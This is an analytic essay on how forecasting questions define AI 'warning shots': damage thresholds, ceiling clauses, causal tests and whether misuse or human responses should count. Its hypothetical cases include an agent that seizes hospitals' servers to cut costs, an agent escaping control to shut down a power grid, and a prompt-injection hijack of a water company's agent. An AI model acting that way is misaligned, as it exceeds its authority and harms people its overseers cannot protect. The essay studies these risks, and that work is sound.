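It isn't clear whether the window also applies to deaths. In the escalating question, the words "within a 3-day period" come at the end of the monetary condition, and they could apply to that condition alone or to both. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 3,000 people a day for a year. Almost 1.1 million people die, but no more than 9,000 in any three days. If the window covers deaths, the epidemic could count only through its economic damage. FRI almost certainly didn't mean to exclude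 such an epidemic, because its clarification of 10 May 2023 gives a terrorist's AI-assisted bioweapon as an example of what should count.

The writer must also decide whether to add up harm from separate incidents. The Manifold question on $1 billion or 100 lives counts only a single event. FRI's escalating question accepts a "series of related events", so a fault that crashed the same model of self-driving car in forty cities might qualify. Another question from *Conditional Trees*, ZD40, adds up all accidental harm from privately developed AI systems by 2040, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or 0.001% of that year's world output. Self-driving cars that killed 100 people a year for ten years, in unrelated crashes, would satisfy it. No single crash would be a warning shot, though the total might still be informative.

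The definition must also say which losses count as damage, because otherwise a large fall in share prices could qualify as an AI disaster. On 16 May 2023, while the project was under way, FRI clarified this for the escalating question. Its monetary criterion covers "economic damages", as in lists of natural disasters by cost, and excludes "financial losses" such as a fall in a company's market value. Less than two years later, the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set off a sell-off in technology shares. A reader of the post *Probability of AI caused disaster* put the effect at about $1 trillion and asked whether it counted. The reply was that all but two of the post's questions explicitly excluded it.

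People easily lose this distinction when they summarise a threshold. MIT's researchers wrote of $100 billion in "damage", which Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported as "financial loss". Under FRI's clarification those are different quantities, and a fall in the stock market can cause financial loss without any damage.

FRI's clarification leaves some cases open. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an AI agent did the same, the money would change hands but nothing would be destroyed. SB 53 refers to "loss of property", which seems to cover the theft. That wording less clearly covers most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage, which came from lost business rather than from broken or missing property. A list of disasters by cost doesn't settle whether the theft should count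 either, since disasters such as earthquakes don't involve theft.

Inflation lowers the real value of a threshold that doesn't name a price year. The LessWrong draft and JL50 use 2021 dollars, and "Warning shot" uses 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between those years, so $1 billion in 2021 dollars is about $1.12 billion in 2023 dollars. HS40 gives a price year for the size of the company but not for the $10 billion of damage. PV50 covers any time before 2050 and gives no price year for its $1 billion. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2050 would buy what $450 million bought in 2023, so an event less than half as bad would meet the threshold. ZD40 avoids the problem by using a share of world output.

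Even with all this settled, experts may disagree about the total. Parametrix's $5.4 billion covers only large American companies, and some estimates of the CrowdStrike outage's worldwide cost reach $10 billion or more. With a $10 billion threshold, the answer would depend on whose estimate the resolver picked. Death counts can be uncertain too. The official toll of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64 for almost a year, until the government raised it to 2,975, which would have changed the answer to a question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths from no to yes. The criteria should therefore name a source in advance, or at least a rule, such as taking the median of the published estimates one year after the event.

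### Disruption that kills nobody

Some events that worry experts would kill no one and destroy no property. FRI's question about administrative disempowerment, CX30, measures harm by how many people lose access to something and for how long. Meeting any one of its five conditions is enough.

| AI systems in one country … | Share affected | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| freeze assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year |
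| keep people from voting (liberal democracies only) | 5% of voting-age citizens | one national election |
| restrict travel or movement | more than 3% of residents | 3 months |
| restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it | more than 10% of the population | 3 months |
| legally restrict access to some housing or jobs | more than 5% of citizens | 1 year |

McCaslin and colleagues gave reference figures for four of the thresholds that show how far each is from current practice. About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction, and the voting threshold is twice that. About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry, which can limit where they live, and the housing threshold is 25 times that. The US No Fly List had 81,000 names in 2016. Even if all of those people had lived in the United States, the movement threshold would be about 120 times their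 share of the population.

Ordinary events come much closer to meeting the asset part of the threshold. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over suspected financial crime, equivalent to about 1.2% of the population. Some people may have had more than one account frozen, and many of the freezes may have lasted much less than a year, but a small change to a bank's automated screening could bring the harm near the threshold.

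The internet condition might be the easiest to meet. A government could require websites to use AI to estimate users' ages and keep everyone under 16 off social media. Children under 16 make up more than 10% of the population in nearly every country, so such a law might cause the question to resolve yes after three months, even if it worked as intended.

Under a percentage threshold, an event in a small country can also qualify by harming very few people. One percent of Americans is more than 3 million people, while one percent of Tuvaluans is about 100. CX30 sets no minimum population, although another question in the same project, about robots taking over physical work, considers only countries with at least 20 million people. A similar minimum would keep a local banking dispute in a very small country from counting as a warning shot in a question about human extinction.

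FRI also posted a slightly edited version of the question on Manifold, titled *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment*. The market probability was 34% in March 2025. A commenter objected that most people would take the name to mean an AI taking over a national government through blackmail, wealth or force, and that the criteria were far from this. The thresholds are precise, but a forecaster who goes by the title will picture a much more frightening event than the criteria require.

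### The ceiling clause

All these numbers are minimums. Human extinction would meet a threshold of 10,000 deaths, so it would count as both the warning shot and the catastrophe unless the definition also has an upper limit.

Suppose a forecaster gives the condition C a probability of 4%, and in a quarter of those cases the event is itself extinction. In the other three quarters, people survive the event, and a later catastrophe follows 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 futures, C happens in 40. The event is extinction in 10 of those, and a later catastrophe follows in 6 of the other 30, so P(U | C) is 16 out of 40, or 40%.

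A ceiling clause excludes any event that is itself the target outcome. C then covers only the 30 futures with survivors, and P(U | C) is 6 out of 30, or 20%. The forecaster hasn't changed her mind about anything. If her overall probability of catastrophe is 5%, as in the earlier examples, the clause also affects the futures without C:

| Out of 1,000 futures | Without the clause | With the clause |
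|---|---|---|
| C happens | 40 | 30 |
| … and ends in catastrophe | 16 | 6 |
| **P(U \| C)** | **40%** | **20%** |
| C does not happen | 960 | 970 |
| … and ends in catastrophe | 34 | 44 |
| **P(U \| not-C)** | **3.5%** | **4.5%** |

The gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks from more than 36 percentage points to about 15. Most of the gap in the first column came from counting the catastrophe itself as a warning shot.

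Let e be the share of C in which the event is the catastrophe, and r the chance that a catastrophe follows in the rest. P(U | C) is r with the clause and e + (1 − e) × r without it, which here is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. Without the clause, two experts who agree that r is 20% can still give different answers if only one thinks extinction could come before the deadline. People who are very worried about AI tend to expect the catastrophe sooner, so leaving out the clause will exaggerate their disagreement with skeptics about what a warning would mean.

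Neither "Warning shot" nor the escalating question sets an explicit upper limit on harm. In the escalating question, the second disaster could be the extinction itself, provided that a smaller disaster came first. CX50, which asks about AI causing more than a million deaths by 2050, has something like an accidental upper limit, because some experts must survive to serve on the panel that assesses the world's response.

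The simplest clause is that the event must not itself meet the definition of the target outcome. This clause needs care if the catastrophe unfolds over time. An AI system might kill 10,000 people on the first day of an attack and everyone else within six weeks. The first day could count as a warning shot, though people would have little time to act on it. A writer interested in warnings that people can use could require that the catastrophe not follow within, say, twelve months. Catastrophes that followed sooner would then fall under not-C, along with others that came without useful warning.

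The ceiling should also be exactly where the target outcome begins. FRI's 2026 survey defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If the ceiling for a warning shot were 1%, a disaster that killed 5% would be neither a warning shot nor the catastrophe, and the forecaster would have to treat that future as one without a warning. With a 10% ceiling, the resolver may have to wait up to five years to learn whether a disaster has stayed below it. The definition in Rosenberg and colleagues' study is even harder to use as a ceiling, because it includes a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million for at least a million years. A writer who uses that target outcome needs a separate ceiling that someone can check, such as a minimum number of survivors one year after the event.

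## When does the harm count as the AI's doing?

Once a definition has thresholds for deaths and damage, its author still has to decide what part AI must play in them. Many definitions cover this with one word, such as "cause", which leaves forecasters to sort out three separate questions:

- Did AI make the difference, so that the harm would have stayed below the threshold without it?
- Did any person intend the harm?
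- Did the AI system go beyond its instructions?

If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, this is misuse, even if AI makes all the difference to the death toll, because a person intends the deaths and the chatbot only does what he asks. If a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to tidy up its files, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers to get more storage, this is an autonomous failure. AI makes the difference here too, but nobody intends the harm and the agent goes beyond its instructions. If a program misreads a patient's scan, this is an ordinary accident, because nobody intends the harm and the program attempts the task it was built for but gets it wrong.

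### FRI's rule of 10 May 2023

FRI's escalating question asked whether AI systems would have "caused" two disasters by 2030. In its clarification of 10 May 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues include in an appendix, FRI explained that it wanted to capture harm from AI acting autonomously and harm that would have been impossible without major advances in AI. A terrorist's bioweapon counts if AI made it much more dangerous than anything he could otherwise have got. AI drones in the war in Ukraine don't count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without them.

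The decision then goes to a panel of researchers, more than 80% of whom must believe that the event would not have passed the thresholds for deaths or damage without developments in AI after 2022. This is a but-for test, under which AI caused the event if the event would not have happened without it. Because that is the only criterion, the test covers misuse as well as autonomous failure.

The panel's rule doesn't quite match the rest of the clarification. If an autonomous system built entirely with methods from 2021 killed 100,000 people, the panel would have to answer no, although FRI had said that autonomous harm would count. The drone example also seems to set a stricter standard than the rule. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 30% chance that a terrorist would have killed as many people without AI. Under the rule she votes yes, because she thinks the deaths probably wouldn't have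 happened otherwise. But the drones were excluded because similar violence could plausibly have happened anyway, and that is true here too.

Applying the but-for test to a threshold has another odd result. The escalating question's first threshold is 10,000 deaths. An attack that kills 12,000 people with AI counts if it would have killed 9,000 without it, although AI added only 3,000 deaths. An attack that kills a million doesn't count if it would have killed half a million without AI, because it would have passed the threshold anyway. The question's writer could avoid this by applying the threshold to the extra deaths, so that an attack counts only if AI added at least 10,000.

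Because the threshold is "more than 80%", the answer is no if a panel of ten votes eight to two to blame AI. At least nine must agree, and a panel of five must be unanimous. If each panellist independently had a 90% chance of voting yes, a panel of ten would reach at least nine votes about 74% of the time, while a panel of five would be unanimous about 59% of the time. Real panellists would share evidence, so their votes wouldn't be independent, but the answer could still depend on the size of the panel, which the clarification doesn't specify.

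The panellists were to be people who worked in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. FRI used the same 80% rule for the target outcome, for which it specified that half the panel should work on global health and half on long-run risks to humanity. On a panel of ten, two doubters from either half could prevent a yes verdict.

A high bar moves doubtful cases from C into not-C. A disaster that eight out of ten experts blame on AI then falls in the same group as the futures where nothing happened. A forecaster who expects such disputes should therefore raise her P(U | not-C). She also has to predict how a group of researchers will vote.

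### When AI is in all the software

In 2023, it was fairly easy to imagine a disaster without the latest AI. By 2030, AI may have written much of the code that runs banks, hospitals and power grids. If a faulty update then brings down millions of computers, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, the mistake may well be in a file written by AI. In that case, the outage wouldn't have happened without post-2022 AI. But programmers caused outages before, and without AI they would probably have caused others.

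The drone example suggests that such an outage shouldn't count, because something similar could have happened anyway. The panel's rule refers to "the 'warning shot' event", which a panellist could take to mean this particular outage or any outage this bad. If she takes it to mean this particular outage, the but-for test becomes easier to pass every year, even if AI gets no more dangerous.

Suppose that 40 of a forecaster's 1,000 futures contain a large autonomous failure, and that 12 of those 40 end in catastrophe. In the other 960, the chance of catastrophe is 4%, so P(U) is about 5% overall. In 500 of those 960, an ordinary programming mistake causes a huge outage. If AI writes a tenth of the software and the panel blames AI for a tenth of the outages, 50 of these futures also satisfy C, but the number rises to 450 if both shares are nine tenths.

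| | AI writes a tenth of the software | AI writes nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous failures | 40 futures, 12 catastrophes | 40 futures, 12 catastrophes |
| Outages blamed on AI | 50 futures, 2 catastrophes | 450 futures, 18 catastrophes |
| P(C) | 9% | 49% |
| **P(U \| C)** | **16%** | **6%** |

The forecaster has the same view of autonomous failures in both columns. Her answer falls by ten points only because she expects programmers to use AI more.

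HS40, the question about companies that do as much damage as an oil spill, has an undated version of this problem. Its panel must conclude that the harm would not have occurred without the AI systems the company used. By 2045, the question's deadline for the first disaster, a large company may use AI in every department, in which case nobody will know what it would have done without AI. A question writer can make the comparison easier by naming a substitute for the AI. For example, the panel could ask whether a similar company using the best non-AI software would probably have done as much damage.

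### Wordings that look at intention

Some questions in McCaslin and colleagues' *Conditional Trees* depend on what people intended. ZD40, which adds up harm over many years, counts only "accidental" damage from privately developed and deployed AI, meaning damage "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". The expert who suggested the question had in mind technology companies paying more than $1 billion in compensation for harm from misaligned AI. The finished question doesn't mention misalignment, so it would also count harm caused by a self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian in the rain.

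ZD40's definition leaves out the user. If a terrorist gets help from a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, the company designed and deployed the system and didn't want anyone to die, so the attack seems to count as an accident. But if the terrorist downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, he has arguably deployed it himself, and the same attack is no longer accidental. FRI surely didn't mean the answer to depend on whose computer he used. Adding "or used" after "deployed" would exclude both attacks.

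CX50, the question about a million deaths, comes closer to this. A panel must decide that no human with "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions intended the deaths. A terrorist who directs a chatbot has that control, so his attack doesn't count. The condition applies only "if such humans exist", so a system that nobody controls can still qualify.

CX50's wording may exclude a war caused by AI systems, which was one of the examples its expert was worried about. Suppose an army's AI mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles, and the army's generals order an attack in response. They control the AI, at least nominally, and they intend to kill the enemy. The panel could reasonably say that the deaths were intended, even though the AI's mistake started the war. The war would count if the panel instead asked whether the generals would still have wanted those deaths had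 they known the facts.

Two other questions from the project don't require the AI to intend the harm. JL50's expert was worried about deceptive AI, but the question requires only that AI systems "cause" the harm. PV50 excludes an incident only if later analyses attribute it entirely to human error or malice. A terrorist attack using AI could therefore count if investigators put even part of the blame on the model's poor safeguards.

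### How regulators describe the link

Regulators need a definition for a different purpose, to learn about problems early. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. These include death, serious damage to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

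Under the but-for test in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test is looser than FRI's. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 12,000 people, and without AI a cruder attack would have killed 11,000 others. The harm in its concrete form depends on AI, but the death toll would have exceeded 10,000 either way, so FRI's panel should answer no.

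The Commission also counts harm that an AI system causes indirectly. In one of its examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient suffers. But the Commission counts harm only when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents caused by unexpected use or unexpected user errors.

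The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses broader wording. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event in which harm results, even indirectly, from an AI system's "development, use or malfunction". "Use" includes intentional misuse, and the system doesn't have to malfunction. The definition also has no but-for test, so taken literally it covers a death from an AI drone in Ukraine even if artillery would have killed the same soldier.

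The definitions also differ in how much proof they require. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a company must report an incident once it finds a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. A regulator can investigate a mistaken report and close the file, but a forecasting question needs a final answer, so it makes sense for FRI to ask for more certainty. A forecast that borrows the EU's or the OECD's definition will also include its many doubtful and minor cases.

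### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives a strange result when something else would have done the same harm. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a country's power grid at 2:00, but a criminal gang has already planted a program that would have shut it down at 2:05. Under the test, the agent didn't cause the blackout, because it would have happened anyway. Yet the agent did shut down the grid, and most forecasters would want to know about it.

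If the agent and the gang both strike at 2:00, and either attack alone would have been enough to cause the blackout, the blackout is overdetermined. Neither attacker counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the blackout would still have happened if only the other had attacked.

The legal scholar Richard Wright set out the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test for such cases in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. The agent's attack and the grid's weak defences were enough for a blackout without the gang, but the weak defences alone were not, so the agent is a cause. By the same reasoning, the gang is also a cause if it too strikes at 2:00. A program set for 2:05 isn't a cause, because it could have caused the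 blackout only if the grid had still been running then, and it wasn't.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach similar results with equations. Let A mean that the agent attacks, G that the gang has planted its program, R that the gang's program brings down the grid, and B that there is a blackout. Each is either true or false:

R = G and not A

B = A or R

In fact the agent attacks, so A is true, R is false and B is true. If we make A false and let everything else follow, R becomes true and the blackout still happens, so the agent fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl also let us hold some variables at their actual values while we change A. The gang's program didn't bring down the grid, so we can keep R false. If we then make A false, there is no blackout, so the agent is an actual cause.

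When both attacks come at 2:00, the equation is just B = A or G, so if G is held at its actual value, the blackout happens even without A. Under Halpern's revised 2015 definition, the two attacks together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also allows some changes to the other variables, so each attack is a cause by itself.

Several AI systems can also cause harm together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that only one system contributes to an incident. It cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. It also describes pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by responding to each other, without any explicit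 agreement.

If five companies' trading systems all sell at once, and any three would have been enough to cause a crash, each company can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its system. Under the NESS test, every system is still a cause because it is a necessary member of some group of three that is enough to cause the crash. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring each system's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that system decisive. Here two other systems would have to drop out, so each system's degree of responsibility is one third.

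FRI's rule avoids the difficulty here because its panel imagines a world without any AI developments after 2022, which removes all five systems if they depend on those developments. The difficulty remains only when the other sufficient cause doesn't depend on them, as with the gang. European regulators have a partial answer in separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, those guidelines treat several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose. Applied to incidents, this approach would treat a team of agents working for one company as one system, but probably not the programs of rival petrol stations.

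These theories identify causes that the but-for test misses, but they don't exclude trivial ones. If a terrorist's AI assistant books his train ticket, the but-for test excludes the assistant, since he could have booked the ticket himself. On Halpern and Pearl's approach, we can hold fixed the fact that he didn't, and the assistant then counts as a cause of the attack. AI drones in Ukraine also count as causes of the deaths in their strikes, even if artillery would otherwise have killed the same people.

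The but-for test therefore suits misuse, where the forecaster wants to know whether AI made people more dangerous. For an autonomous failure, what the system did matters more than whether someone else would soon have caused the same harm. FRI's clarification mentions both kinds of event, so its panel could have applied a separate test to each.

*Conditional Trees* uses another standard for its target outcome, in which AI must be a "proximate cause" of the fall in population. Lawyers use this term for a cause connected closely enough to the harm to carry responsibility, and courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable. This standard would exclude the train ticket. But if the condition uses a but-for test and the target outcome requires a proximate cause, a long chain of events could count as a warning shot even though a similar chain ending in extinction might not count as the catastrophe.

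### Five cases

The following hypothetical cases show where the definitions differ. In each one, the event is large enough to count, it would not have happened without post-2022 AI, and private companies built and run the systems.

- **Trading fault:** A power company's AI trading system misreads a price feed and sells electricity that a region needs that night. People die in the blackout.
- **Pathogen:** A terrorist persuades a company's chatbot to help him make a virus that he couldn't have made alone.
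- **Lawful task:** A firm tells an agent to cut its computing costs. The agent takes over other organisations' servers, including those of hospitals, and patients die.
- **Hijacked agent:** Criminals hide instructions on a web page. A water company's agent reads the page, follows the instructions and poisons the supply, as the criminals wanted.
- **Ignored alarm:** An AI controller lets a tank overheat at a chemical plant. A separate alarm sounds, but the operator has heard many false alarms and switches it off. Gas escapes and kills people nearby.

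The table considers only the link between AI and the harm, and leaves aside the definitions' other conditions.

| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system exceed its instructions? | FRI, May 2023 | ZD40 | CX50 | EU draft | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading fault | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathogen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Lawful task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
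| Hijacked agent | Yes | Yes, its owner's | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Ignored alarm | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

All five cases count under FRI's rule, ZD40 and the OECD's definition, although the pathogen case wouldn't count under ZD40 if the terrorist ran the model himself. A forecaster who learned only that a question based on one of these definitions had resolved yes wouldn't know whether to worry about terrorists, careless operators or disobedient AI systems.

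None of the definitions distinguishes the agent with the lawful task from the trading fault. Nobody intended the harm in either case, so a criterion based on intention can't separate them. But only the agent did something nobody had asked for, which is the behaviour Carlsmith and others want to be warned about. To separate the two cases, a definition has to depend on whether the system exceeded its instructions.

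The definition also has to specify whose instructions count. The hijacked agent disobeyed the water company by following the criminals' instructions. The chatbot did what the terrorist asked, but its developer had probably told it to refuse such requests. If breaking the developer's rules were enough, nearly every successful misuse of a protected model would count as the system exceeding its instructions. Under CX50, the classification of the hijacking depends on whether the criminals had "at least nominal control" of the agent. They controlled it in practice, though nominal control remained with the water company.

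The Commission's draft is hard to apply to three of the cases because it depends on what was foreseeable. Developers test whether their models will help with bioweapons, so the terrorist's request was arguably foreseeable misuse. But the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which the draft doesn't cover and which might apply to the chatbot. Someone would also have to decide whether an operator who switches off an alarm after many false alarms has made an "unexpected" error.

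### Should misuse count?

The best reason to include misuse is that the target outcome may include it. Under FRI's 80% rule, if a terrorist used AI to cause human extinction, that would count as an AI catastrophe. An attack with an AI-designed virus that killed 50,000 people would be direct evidence about that route to extinction, because it would show that AI can supply the missing expertise and that the safeguards failed. If the condition excluded misuse, this attack would fall under not-C, even though it would alarm almost everyone.

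If the definition includes misuse, the resolver also doesn't have to establish what people intended. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, its owner may claim that it acted alone, and investigators may have only the company's records. Under the EU's rules, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later study of the causes. Where no such rules apply, the evidence may disappear before a panel meets.

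However, misuse is weak evidence about whether people can control AI systems. A chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants, and a world where chatbots obey their users could still be safe from an AI takeover. Counting both misuse and resistance to human control as warning shots also hides how likely the forecaster thinks catastrophe is after each. The forecaster whose warning shots included 100 cases of misuse and 20 of systems resisting control expected catastrophe in 10% of the misuse cases and 40% of the resistance cases. If the condition covers both, she has to answer 15%, since 18 of the 120 futures end in catastrophe. That figure would mislead someone deciding how to respond to either kind of event.

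FRI's results suggest that different people would learn from different events. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most informative questions for the skeptics tended to be about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI, while those for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research. An AI-assisted pathogen might therefore change a skeptic's views a good deal and a concerned expert's only a little. In the study's survey about the next thousand years, FRI listed misuse separately from extinction that AI causes intentionally or unintentionally.

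It is therefore better to ask about misuse and autonomous failure as separate conditions, each with its own P(C) and P(U | C). If there is room for only one condition, it should match the outcome being forecast. The condition should include misuse if the outcome is extinction from any use of AI, and exclude it if the outcome is AI takeover.

With two conditions, some events will need a rule to decide which one they fall under. The hijacked agent belongs under misuse, since the criminals wanted all the harm that followed. But suppose an extortionist tells an agent to shut down one hospital's computers for a day, and the agent instead attacks 400 hospitals, killing 11,000 people. He intended some harm, but nothing on that scale. The simplest rule is to subtract the harm a person intended and compare the rest with the threshold. If he was prepared to let 20 people die, the other 10,980 deaths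 still exceed the 10,000 threshold for an autonomous failure.

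## Should the definition say how people respond?

Some definitions of a warning shot describe not only the deaths, the damage and the role of AI, but also how people respond, such as by taking fright, passing laws or carrying on as before. Although a warning that nobody heeds hardly seems like a warning, including the response gives the forecaster part of the answer, because a disaster that governments handle well leads to a very different future from one they ignore.

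### Definitions by effect

Under the EA Forum's definition, a global catastrophe is a warning shot only if it indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned. AI warning shots would then make people safer by definition, because a disaster that didn't reduce the risk wouldn't count as one.

Suppose a forecaster expects a large AI disaster in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. In 60 of these, people respond well enough to reduce the risk, and 3 of those end in extinction. In the other 40, the response fails, and 12 end in extinction. Her probability of extinction given a disaster is therefore 15 out of 100, or 15%, but given a warning shot in the EA Forum's sense it is 3 out of 60, or 5%, because that definition excludes every future in which the response failed.

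This doesn't guarantee that P(U | C) is lower than P(U | not-C). Big AI disasters are more likely in futures where AI is hard to control, and those futures may stay riskier than average even after a good response. But to check whether the condition was met, a resolver would need to know how likely extinction would have been without the disaster, which even a clairvoyant who knows everything about the actual future might not know.

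*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* also defines the term by effect, but doesn't require a catastrophe. It describes a single event, such as the launch of Sputnik, that makes people see where they are heading and change course. The 1957 launch hurt nobody, but it shocked the United States into spending far more on science. Historians can recognise such an event afterwards, but a forecaster who has to assume "a Sputnik moment for AI" knows how people reacted without knowing what event they reacted to.

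The original poster in a 2020 LessWrong discussion required a warning shot to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as AI researchers and government officials, who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. A survey could in principle measure this effect. One commenter called this a high bar and expected COVID-19 to fail it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics. The commenter added that, by this standard, there would probably never be another warning shot for any existential risk.

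The bar also depends on who is still a sceptic when the event happens. Suppose three AI disasters, a few years apart, each persuade 40% of the remaining sceptics. Only about 22% of the original sceptics are then left, but none of the disasters counts as a warning shot, whereas a single disaster that persuaded 51% would count despite leaving 49% unmoved.

People may also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of the Cold War, when commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times. Some people take these near misses as proof of how dangerous the weapons are. Others conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since nobody has bombed a city with one since 1945. If the definition depends on the reaction, a forecaster has to predict which view will prevail before she can say whether a near miss with AI would count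 as a warning shot.

### Four ideas from interview to question

Experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* often brought up people's responses unprompted. At least eight of the ideas that McCaslin and colleagues collected include how people react.

The interviewers had asked for events with at least a 10% chance, but the experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely ones. FRI's question writers sometimes removed a condition to make a yes more likely, which also gave forecasters less to think about. Four of the ideas show how this process could affect the response.

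| Question | The expert's idea | What the question kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 | AI shuts many people out of some part of public life, as a blacklist would, and the response is inadequate | The exclusion | The inadequate response |
| CX50 | AI systems that control physical things kill people, for example by causing a war, and the policy response is inadequate | The deaths and the inadequate response | Disasters with a million deaths or fewer |
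| JL50 | Deceptive AI does costly harm, nobody has good ideas for stopping it, and politicians take little interest | The costly harm | The deception, the lack of ideas and the political neglect |
| MD40 | An AI disaster leads the US, China, Israel and others to cooperate closely on alignment, under people who know about existential risk | Cooperation between the US and China, and the well-informed leaders | The disaster |

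CX30's expert had in mind responses such as a poor workaround or measures taken for show. Nothing in the finished question refers to these, but most of its conditions set a minimum duration, which gives a limited indication of how well people responded. If AI systems keep people's assets frozen for a whole year, nobody has fixed the problem within that year. The voting condition has no minimum duration. A single election is enough to meet it, so a government could scrap the faulty system the next day and the question would still resolve yes.

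CX50 sets a condition directly on the response. Within two years of the million deaths, a panel of experts must find that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the following three years by less than 10%.

It isn't clear whether the 10% reduction means 10% of the original chance or ten percentage points. Suppose another such incident would have had an 8% chance without any response, and governments bring it down to 4%. That halves the risk but lowers it by only four percentage points. If the panel counts in percentage points, no response in this example could be good enough, since even eliminating the risk would lower it by only eight.

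If the panel counts in proportions, a small reduction in risk is enough. A response that cut the chance of another million deaths from 60% to 50% would reduce it by a sixth, so the question would resolve no, though the expert who suggested it would surely call that response inadequate. The three-year window also favours emergency measures. A treaty that took five years to come into force might do nothing within the window, however much it helped later. And because the panel must give its verdict by 2050, a disaster in 2049 might come too late to count.

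JL50 requires a second disaster instead of political neglect, which avoids the need for a panel. After a first disaster by 2040, another that meets the same minimum size must follow at least two years later and by 2050. The gap gives people time to respond, and a second disaster suggests that they didn't, or that their response failed.

Whether a second disaster happens is weak evidence of how governments responded to the first. Suppose such disasters come at random, once every ten years on average if nobody acts and half as often if governments respond well. If the first happens at the start of 2035, a second would count if it happened in the 13 years from 2037 to 2050. The chance of at least one in that period is 73% if nobody acts and 48% if governments respond well, so a second disaster is only about one and a half times as likely after neglect. It could also have a different cause from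 the first. Even if regulators responded perfectly to a disaster caused by self-driving cars, a trading system could cause the next one.

MD40's expert was the only one of the four who imagined a good response. The finished question asks whether, by 2050, there will be an intergovernmental organisation that promotes AI standards and checks that members follow them. Its members must include the US and China, its budget must be at least $20 million, and a panel drawn from the leaders of alignment organisations must agree that its leadership understands existential risk from AI. The US and China could set up such a body after a trade summit, without any disaster, so a forecast conditioned on MD40 may be useful but isn't conditioned on a warning shot.

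FRI's classification still reflects the original ideas. It lists JL50 and MD40 as questions that combine "death / harm" with "political response", but JL50's text includes no political response and MD40's includes no death or harm.

The writers used other substitutes too. HS40's expert worried about companies that don't respond to feedback, and the question requires a second disaster of the same general type within five years, although a different company may cause it. ZD40 asks whether the damage in the last three years of the 2030s stays close to its worst level. VL70, which concerns a world that spends heavily on AI while alignment remains hard, treats politicians as inattentive unless the US Congress mentions AI safety or alignment about as often as it mentioned COVID-19 in 2021. Congress could meet that threshold without passing any laws on AI safety. CG40, an idea entirely about whether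 regulation keeps up with powerful AI, never became a finished question.

### Reasons to include the response

If a definition leaves out the response, forecasters will imagine one, as the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) concerned participants did with "escalating warning shots". FRI thought the experts who answered CX30 might have imagined a poor response. If so, their forecasts assumed a condition that the question writers had removed.

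Stating the response would at least give everyone the same one to imagine. It may also make a question more informative. Superforecasters rated 23 questions by how much they expected to learn from the answers, and CX50 came first. They expected to learn 6.34% as much from it as from finding out directly whether AI causes extinction. CX30 came second with 3.55%.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Only seven superforecasters rated CX50, the experts didn't rate it at all, and the high score depended on one person. On average, the seven thought extinction 23 times as likely if the event happened. If six of them hadn't changed their estimates, the seventh would have had to multiply theirs by about 156. An increase that large is coherent only for someone who gives the event a chance below 0.7%, while the group gave it about 6%.

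FRI also did not ask the same people about a million deaths without any condition on how people respond. That question might have been almost as informative, or more so, because the deaths alone would have been more probable than the deaths and the response together.

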